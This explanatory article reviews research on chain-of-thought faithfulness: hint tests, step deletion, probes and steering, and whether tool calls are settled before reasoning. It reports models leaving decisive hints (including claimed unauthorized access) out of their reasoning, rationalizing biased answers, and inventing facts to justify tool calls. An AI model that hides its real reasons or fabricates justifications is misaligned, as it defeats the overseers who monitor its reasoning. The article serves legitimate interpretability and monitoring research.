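A graph can't show what the model would have done if a step had been different. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with a method they call continuation-based causal testing:

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly, using at least three written steps.
2. Alter one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.
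3. Delete everything after the altered step.
4. Make the model continue from there, without a new turn in which it could start over.
5. Compare the new answer with the original and sort the outcome.

In a bypass, the model ignores the altered step and still gets the right answer. In a correction, it points out the error and recovers. In propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. Suppose someone changed the refund agent's 27 to 17 and deleted the reasoning after it. The agent might refuse the refund without using the 17 (bypass), write that the number should be 27 (correction), or count 23 days and pay the refund (propagation).

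Jia and Mu ran the test on three small models, using the GSM8K word problems, the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, and the harder reasoning puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard. The altered steps propagated at these rates:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

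Without alterations, Gemma's accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed the altered steps more often on the benchmarks where it was less accurate. But the type of alteration also differed. Jia and Mu changed numbers and arithmetic operations on GSM8K, while on the other two they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

They therefore tried both types of alteration on easy and hard problems. Changed numbers propagated 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. False statements propagated 6.5% of the time on GSM8K and 18.6% of the time on the multistep arithmetic. Difficulty raised both rates, but the type of error also mattered a lot on the hard arithmetic, where a wrong number directly corrupts the calculation.

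Across all 28,584 of Gemma's continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that Jia and Mu's statistical model explained, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. The figure for difficulty is somewhat inflated, because their model measured difficulty by ranking groups of tasks and so counted any other difference between those groups as difficulty too. A comparison within MMLU is less affected by such differences because every question has the same format. Propagation in MMLU ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts, and it tended to be higher in subjects where Gemma was less accurate.

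The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Software had marked some right answers as wrong, especially where the answer was a word or a letter. Two people checked a random sample and classified 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases as propagation, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks didn't change.

Bypass and correction are harder to tell apart. The share of bypasses among the cases that didn't propagate ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave the judging model.

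Across Gemma's three benchmarks, early alterations also propagated more often than late ones (33.5% versus 22.5%), partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason, followed the altered steps much less often than Llama did. Its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was only 20.2%, so it was not simply a stronger model. But Jia and Mu altered the steps it wrote after its main reasoning, so it may still have had a correct solution to return to. Its results also came from only 1,603 continuations, and the selection favoured longer solutions. Training in reasoning may well have made the model better at resisting errors, but the test doesn't show how it would handle a mistake during its main reasoning.

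### Planted errors and a model's own

Experimenters plant errors so they can compare the same problem with and without the mistake. But Jia and Mu acknowledge that their alterations don't look like anything a model would write by itself. A model may recover easily from an obvious planted mistake and still miss its own.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and let it continue. On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters explicitly corrected the mistake less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, they carried it through to a wrong result at the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the mistake more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500, a set of harder math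 problems.

The models also recovered on new problems written in the style of GSM8K, so memory of the published answers doesn't explain the recovery. They sometimes recovered even when Phan and colleagues hid the question, which suggests they weren't just solving the problem again from the beginning.

The models rarely recovered from natural errors. On GSM8K without planted mistakes, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended in a wrong result 17.5% of the time. Its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases, which was the highest recovery rate among the four models. This is consistent with *ReasoningFlow*, which found that reasoning models correct many errors along the way, because Phan and colleagues counted only the errors that survived to the end of the reasoning.

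The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. They usually solve GSM8K problems, so most planted errors were in problems they could solve. Natural errors are concentrated in problems that are hard for them, where whatever caused the mistake may also prevent them from detecting it. Even so, a shop should not assume that an agent that catches planted miscounts will also catch its own.

Planted errors are more realistic when the danger comes from outside the model. Jia and Mu mention false tool results, retrieved documents, and reasoning passed on by another agent. If a warehouse system sends the refund agent a wrong number, the agent is in much the same position as a model in these experiments.

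### How models detect errors internally

If a model carries an error to the end of its written reasoning and still answers correctly, its computation must have compensated for the error in a way it didn't write down. Phan and colleagues looked for traces of this in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations to distinguish correct answers that followed corrupted reasoning from those that followed sound reasoning. The probes did so almost perfectly.

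A probe could succeed at this just by recognizing the corrupted text, even if the model had not detected an error. Phan and colleagues therefore also compared cases where the model recovered from corrupted reasoning with cases where it did not, and found that the model's activations differed between these too.

They then averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. They call the result a critique vector, and it was associated with words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". Adding it to a running model's activations made the model better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. This is evidence that the vector affects error detection rather than just being correlated with it.

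Jia and Mu had less success in changing what a model did after an altered step. Their probes were 75% accurate at predicting whether Gemma would bypass, correct or propagate the error, but always guessing the most common outcome would have been about 67% accurate. An earlier version seemed 99.9% accurate, mainly because its training labels partly reflected the type of alteration.

Pushing Gemma's activations along a single direction did not change the outcome. A stronger push, using eight directions at once, changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases of propagation tested at that setting. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Finding a mistake when asked to look for one is also easier than abandoning a line of reasoning already under way.

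## Whether the final answer depends on the written steps

If an agent gets the right answer despite a wrong step, its answer may not depend on its correct steps either. Continuation-based causal testing, which alters a step and lets the model continue, can show whether the answer depends on that step. Other tests change the prompt, delete steps, or ask for the answer before the reasoning is finished. These tests don't all measure the same thing, and the same reasoning can pass one and fail another.

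### Planted hints

In a hint test, researchers add a cue to the prompt that should not affect the answer. They check whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and that the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning argued for the option they picked and never mentioned the pattern.

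The blogger nostalgebraist explains the logic in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). If a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, runs with similar reasoning should end in the same answer. Here the cue changed the answer without appearing in any of the reasoning, so the question must affect the answer at least partly by another route.

Anthropic ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and that the correct answer was A. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average,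 so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

Anthropic then trained Claude on hard math and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also disclose more. The disclosure rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the questions did not require written reasoning, and that it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on a task that did.

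Models differ greatly in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended little on model size and more on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

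The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. For those figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent the remaining cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. A single faithfulness percentage for R1 therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

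Even when the reasoning mentions a hint, the reply to the user often doesn't. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of these models. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the reply did. A manager who reads only the agent's replies would miss most of the influences disclosed in the reasoning.

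### What an unmentioned hint proves

If a hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete, but the model may still have relied on the steps it wrote. Suppose a customer's angry tone leads the refund agent to count days from the order date instead of the delivery date, and the higher count leads it to refuse. The reasoning never mentions the tone, but the refusal still depends on the written count.

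Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used mediation analysis to separate the part of a hint's effect on the final answer that passes through the written reasoning from the part that doesn't. They found that some of the effect passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on the reasoning that had failed the hint test, which was at least 80% of cases in three small Llama and Gemma models. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. They also trained the models to unlearn individual steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the model's answer. Much of the reasoning that failed the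 hint test therefore affected the answer by another measure.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many omissions are a result of compression, since a short text can't list every influence. If so, a model that writes several explanations should mention the hint in at least one of them. For each question, they took n samples in which the hint had changed the answer, c of which mentioned it. The chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint is then

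1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this came close to 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra samples made little difference.

The result for Gemma is less reassuring than it seems. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its samples would also have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen samples, but a manager reviewing a refund reads only one explanation.

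### Contradictory answers without a hint

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning about the hemispheres was correct. It also answered no, wrongly, in 126 of 200 runs when asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. In one of those runs, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Either argument looks reasonable by itself, but a model that applied the same standard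 to both questions would not have used both.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was one where that leaning pointed to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini showed a consistent bias in 13% of question pairs, the highest rate. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two of 4,834 pairs) for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking. These rates can't be compared with the share of hints that go unmentioned, because they measure bias across pairs of questions.

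More reasoning didn't always help. When Claude's thinking budget rose from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate went up slightly. Claude had often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, but with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons to say yes or no.

The wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reach its answer by reasoning from those facts. This could explain many of the cases, because in a median of 52% of a model's unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the type of argument didn't. But in a median of 18%, the model used the same facts and switched arguments. Probes also detected part of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that the models were justifying an answer they were already biased towards.

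*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found more unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by changing details of a prompt and observing what the model did. In some cases the reasoning left out such an important part of the decision that a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it, even though the reasoning gave no false cause.

Even when a model's answer is correct, its written steps may not justify it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, one of which asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and correctly answered that only n = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model identified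 the step as invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying one. Even a good argument may have had little to do with the answer.

### Removing one step at a time

Hint tests and paired questions assess the reasoning as a whole. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether individual steps matter by deleting one sentence at a time and asking 16 models for the answer again. They called a step necessary if deleting it changed the answer. The table shows the share of necessary steps for five of the models on two tasks, classifying reviews as positive or negative and solving GSM8K math problems.

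| Model | Reviews | Math |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Kimi-K2.5 needed its written reasoning as a whole to solve the math problems, even though almost no single sentence was essential. It solved 96% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 2% when it had to answer directly.

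The likely explanation is redundancy. Suppose the refund agent writes, in three sentences, that 27 days of November remained, that six days of December make 33, and that 33 is more than 30. The total of 33 still appears if someone deletes either the first sentence or the second. The agent refuses the refund either way, so neither sentence looks necessary, although the agent may have needed both to work out the total.

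A network can also have more than one internal route to an answer, so that another takes over when one is blocked. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers that √144 is 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", perhaps because it has memorized the fact. A removal test therefore shows whether the model can manage without a step, which is different from whether it used the step when it was there.

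Basu and Chakraborty's experiment with made-up reviews supports the reading that a step is harder to do without when the other steps don't contain the same information. Only 3% of Claude Opus's steps were necessary when a single cue determined the answer, but 35% were when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story".

A high score is hard to interpret too. Deleting one sentence changed o4-mini's verdict on a review about 88% of the time, which is surprising because there are only two possible verdicts and many reviews are clearly positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign of genuine reasoning. But Barez and colleagues warn that a text with a missing step may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model may change its answer because the text is strange. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the deleted sentences presumably came from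 the explanation in its reply.

### Changing activations instead of text

A model that reads an altered step may respond to the visible inconsistency, even if it would not normally rely on that step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to measure this effect by comparing text edits with changes to the model's activations. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and asked it to follow two to six links, writing down each intermediate result. Because the words were made up, the model could not have memorized the answers.

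For each link, they also ran a version with one fact changed so that the step had a different result. They copied the activations from that step into the original run without changing its text, a method called activation patching, and checked whether the final answer switched to the one the new result implied. It switched in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text of the step instead. The gap was widest for the shortest chains, at 20 percentage points.

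Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much a model relies on its steps, but some of the gap between text edits and patching may come from the patching. Even when they patched the original fact in the prompt, the answer switched only 83% of the time, so patching seems to be the weaker intervention. Both methods still indicate that most of the steps mattered in this task, where the answer depends on every link. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the chains grew longer. Patching switched its answer 68% of the time with two links and 30% with six.

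### Resampling from each step

Another approach leaves the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small Qwen3 models after each step and generated 50 new continuations to see how often they reached the original answer. The importance of a step a, written after text s, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q(s, a) is the chance after it. In one geometry problem, a step that began "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step, which suggested checking the problem setup again, had no effect.

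Few steps made a clear difference to the final answer. Many GSM8K solutions had no such step, while nearly every solution to the harder AIME problems had at least one. Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. More capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the best result the data allowed. Training a model for the task helped a good deal on solutions with wrong final answers and much less on those with right ones. A reviewer who skims the reasoning for the step that decided the answer could easily pick the wrong one.

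This measure can also miss steps that the answer depends on, because it picks out steps that changed the course of the reasoning, which routine calculations rarely do. V(s) averages over everything the model might write next. If the refund agent would nearly always go on to count 27 days, the chance of a refusal is already high before it counts them, and the count scores close to zero even if the refusal depends on it.

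### When the answer settles

Instead of generating whole continuations, researchers can cut off the reasoning after each sentence and make the model answer at once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on math, logic and science problems:

1. Cut the reasoning after sentence i.
2. Add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
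3. Record the model's answer and pᵢ, the probability it gives to its preferred answer.
4. Repeat for every sentence and compute the change, Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so confidence tended to jump rather than build gradually. Before the boundary, the model sometimes held other answers with some confidence and then dropped them. After it, the answer hardly changed, even though the model often continued to question and recheck it.

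The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. It often came after 13–23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. In the refund example, the boundary might be the sentence that gives the total as 33. If the agent then wrote "Let me double-check the policy", the refusal would probably already be settled.

Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer there, it kept its original answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary. The comparison is uneven because in the second case the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary, but the result also shows that this earlier reasoning was usually enough to produce the answer.

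If the later text adds little, a model could stop early. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the activations when the answer had settled. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, usually with little loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, a cautious setting cut 26% of the text and kept 98% of the accuracy, while a less cautious one cut 39% and kept 89%. The method did worst on logic puzzles, where it cut only 6% of the text and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

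These results don't show that the second half of a model's reasoning is always useless. Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could already solve without reasoning, and forcing a model to answer early may produce an answer it would otherwise have revised. The later text may also have uses that the test can't detect, such as helping with follow-up questions. Scalena and colleagues didn't test agents, so their results don't show whether a model settles on a tool call as early as it settles on an answer.

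### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

In 2025, Barez and colleagues argued that a chain of thought is not by itself an explanation of what a model did. In the 2026 version of their paper, they say an explanation should identify all the causes that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, though it need not describe every computation. But hint tests show that reasoning can leave out a decisive cause, and removal tests show that it can include steps the answer doesn't need.

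They also think the problem is inherent in these models, because a network does many computations in parallel and text can follow only one line of reasoning at a time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with the results of other addition circuits. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning written beforehand.

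Barez and colleagues worry because people already rely on such explanations. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and in 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument assumed that the text reflects the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

The strongest evidence for the other side comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR pointed out that the hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, so it wrote clues that took some work to use. In one, an email contains a puzzle, and according to a reply, adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. METR paired the clues with math problems that the models could not solve without them, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

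METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not work out without written reasoning, it found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of solving it. This standard was looser than Anthropic's. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models often failed even with hard clues. But a reader can recognize that there was a clue without a mention of it if, for example, the model works out the length of a piece of pasta in the middle of an unrelated math problem.

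METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Detection was easier because METR had prompted the models to use the clues and compared problems they could not solve with problems they could. Still, the reasoning clearly contained a lot of information about what the models were doing.

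The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. METR accepts that nobody should take all of the reasoning at face value, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for monitoring. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which tasks matter. If an agent has to work through a long calculation or plan, it will probably have to write much of it down, and a reader can learn from that. A bias against angry customers requires no calculation, so it can change a refund decision without appearing in the written steps, much like the simple hints that models often did not mention.

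### What an unused step means for an action

Suppose the shop changes the day count in its agent's reasoning many times, and the decision never changes. If no other software uses the count, it makes no difference whether the count is right. A manager who checks it and then approves the refusal has confirmed a number that didn't affect the decision, and hasn't reviewed what did.

The shop could learn more from test orders built like Arcuschin and colleagues' paired questions. It would create two orders that differ only in whether they arrived 23 or 33 days ago, then submit each once with a polite message and once with an angry one. An agent that follows the rule pays both 23-day requests and refuses both 33-day requests. If it pays the polite 23-day request but refuses the angry one, the tone is affecting the decision.

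## Whether a tool call is chosen before the reasoning is written

The commitment boundary showed that a model often settles on its answer partway through its reasoning. It might settle on a tool call even earlier. If the refund agent has already settled on calling the refund tool when it starts writing, the day count it then writes only justifies that choice, and checking the count tells the shop little about why the agent issued the refund. The text alone can't show whether this happened, so researchers look at the model's activations.

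### Probes and steering

At every layer of the network, each token has its own list of activations, usually a few thousand numbers, and a probe makes its prediction from one such list. To build a probe for tool calls, researchers record the activations x at the same point in many runs and note whether each run ended in a call. They then fit a weight for every activation so that the weighted sum gives the probability of a call:

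p = σ(w · x)

Here w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, they test the probe on runs they didn't use to fit it.

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen run that ended in a call than to a randomly chosen run that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Because AUROC measures ranking rather than yes-or-no verdicts, a score of 0.95 does not mean that the probe is right 95% of the time.

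A probe can detect information whether or not the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. For example, a probe could probably tell which language a customer wrote in even if the language had no effect on the refund.

Activation steering, which Phan and colleagues used with their critique vector, tests for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers average the activations from runs with a call (μ₊) and from runs without one (μ₋), and take the difference:

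v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then add a multiple of this difference to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away, with a larger magnitude giving a stronger push. If this changes the model's behaviour and an equally large push in an unrelated direction doesn't, then the direction v is involved in the decision.

### A reading taken before the reasoning

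Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. One of their benchmarks, When2Call, gives a model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty or contain nothing useful. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the tools can't help. For a second test set, they combined simple requests that a tool could handle with requests that matched none of the available tools, all from the BFCL benchmark.

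Just before the first reasoning token, the best probe predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end of it over 80% of the time. Early agreement was lower in a third model, gpt-oss-20b.

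The near-perfect reading at the end is weaker evidence of a decision than it seems, because the next thing the model writes is either a tool call or a reply, and a probe can detect upcoming words without detecting a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) showed this with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B considered several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. But on exam questions, with a different kind of probe, Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to read than the option it was about to mention.

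This objection is weaker against the probe reading taken before the model starts reasoning. At that point, the model's next words are the start of its reasoning, so the probe must have found something that predicts an action hundreds of tokens later.

### Pushing the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models, using a vector computed from the activations just before the reasoning. They tested 100 new examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions flipped:

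| Model and benchmark | From call to no call | From no call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, and it flipped none of the decisions. They needed this control because steering hard enough in any direction can garble a model's reasoning until it guesses. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, saw this when they steered smaller models on yes-or-no questions. Random directions flipped up to about half of the answers, although the direction found by the probe flipped more.

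In one tool-calling example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The early probe estimated a 16% chance of a call. Without steering, the model reasons that the tool can't play music and tells the user so. With steering, its reasoning includes the same limitation but continues, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." The model then makes that call.

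When steering pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call on When2Call, the model often invented support for the call. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared its reasoning with and without steering and sorted the changes into six categories. They agreed on the category in 58 cases. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had made up facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call.

Steering did not change other decisions. When asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, the steered model questioned whether the tool accepted states or only cities. Its reasoning was about three and a half times as long as without steering, but the model made the same tool call.

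Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they begin to reason in text, and that the text often rationalizes a choice that steering has imposed. The second conclusion has good support. The flipped choices are weaker evidence for the first, because Esakkiraja and colleagues added the steering vector both while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so they were also steering the reasoning itself.

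Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, the strongest push towards a call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning switched on and 29% with it switched off. This difference would be odd if the reasoning had no effect. Plausibly, steering changed what the model wrote, and the altered text then led to the call. The Baby Shark reasoning would fit this explanation as well as it fits a decision made in advance.

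### Easy decisions are easy to predict

Even if a probe can predict an agent's decision before the agent writes its reasoning, the reasoning may still affect that decision. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 200 days after delivery. A probe might well predict the refusal before the agent writes anything, because the dates make it very likely. But the agent could still rely on its written count of the days, and if it miscounted and got 20, it might pay the refund.

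Answers are easier to predict early when a task requires less reasoning. Cox and colleagues tried to predict the final answers of five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models before the models had done any reasoning. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, where reasoning often helped little or not at all, the AUROC was at least 0.98. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most on average, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) similarly found that answers to MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, were readable near the start of the reasoning, while answers to the harder GPQA-Diamond questions became readable only gradually.

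Information can also be readable long before the model can act on it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read the carried digits of a sum during the reasoning, but the answer the model would have given usually became reliably correct only near the end.

The same may be true of actions that need planning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose one of the four directions. The average probability it gave its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled,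 typically about halfway through.

Steering also failed in this experiment. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push, whereas swapping in reasoning from another decision changed many of the moves. These results are only loosely comparable with the tool-calling results, because Okcu and colleagues changed the activations of at most 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, while Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed throughout. Still, in the grid task, the preference clearly formed mostly while the model was reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) likewise reports that actions in its agent task followed the written reasoning, and that readings of the model's state without reasoning did not explain them.

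Even when the choice of tool is predictable, the rest of the call may not be. *SPORK* (2026) describes a way to speed up agents by guessing their next call. It forced Qwen3-32B to begin a tool call right after its first token and compared the result with the call the model made after reasoning normally. Across five benchmarks, the tool's name matched 74.6% to 99.6% of the time, while the exact arguments, such as the words of a search, matched 7.6% to 83.9% of the time. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, the name matched 98.3% of the time at the start, but the arguments matched 7.6% of the time. The arguments matched 61.0% of the time after four-fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end.

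The difference between a tool's name and its arguments matters to the shop. Its agent begins nearly every run by looking up an order, so predicting that tool's name takes no insight into the agent. The amount of a later partial refund is an argument, which the agent may have to work out in writing. An error in that calculation could cost the shop money even if the agent was always going to call the refund tool.

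### Where an early tendency comes from

Some of what a probe detects before the reasoning may simply be the model's response to the prompt. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied this mainly in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, and kept the pairs in which a verb such as "write" led to a tool call and a verb such as "discuss" led to an ordinary reply.

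One study traced the tendency to call a tool to the standard text that surrounds a request in an agent's prompt, particularly the template showing how to format a call. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 85% for neutral requests and less than 1% for requests to discuss or analyse something. Without the template, it was close to zero for both. Verbs like "discuss" and "analyse" therefore worked mostly by suppressing a tendency that the template had created.

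Gong and colleagues used the average difference between the two kinds of request as a steering vector, which controlled tool calls in seven models. They also tested it on Qwen3-8B in the middle of long customer-service conversations with many tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect (1.5% and 0%, respectively).

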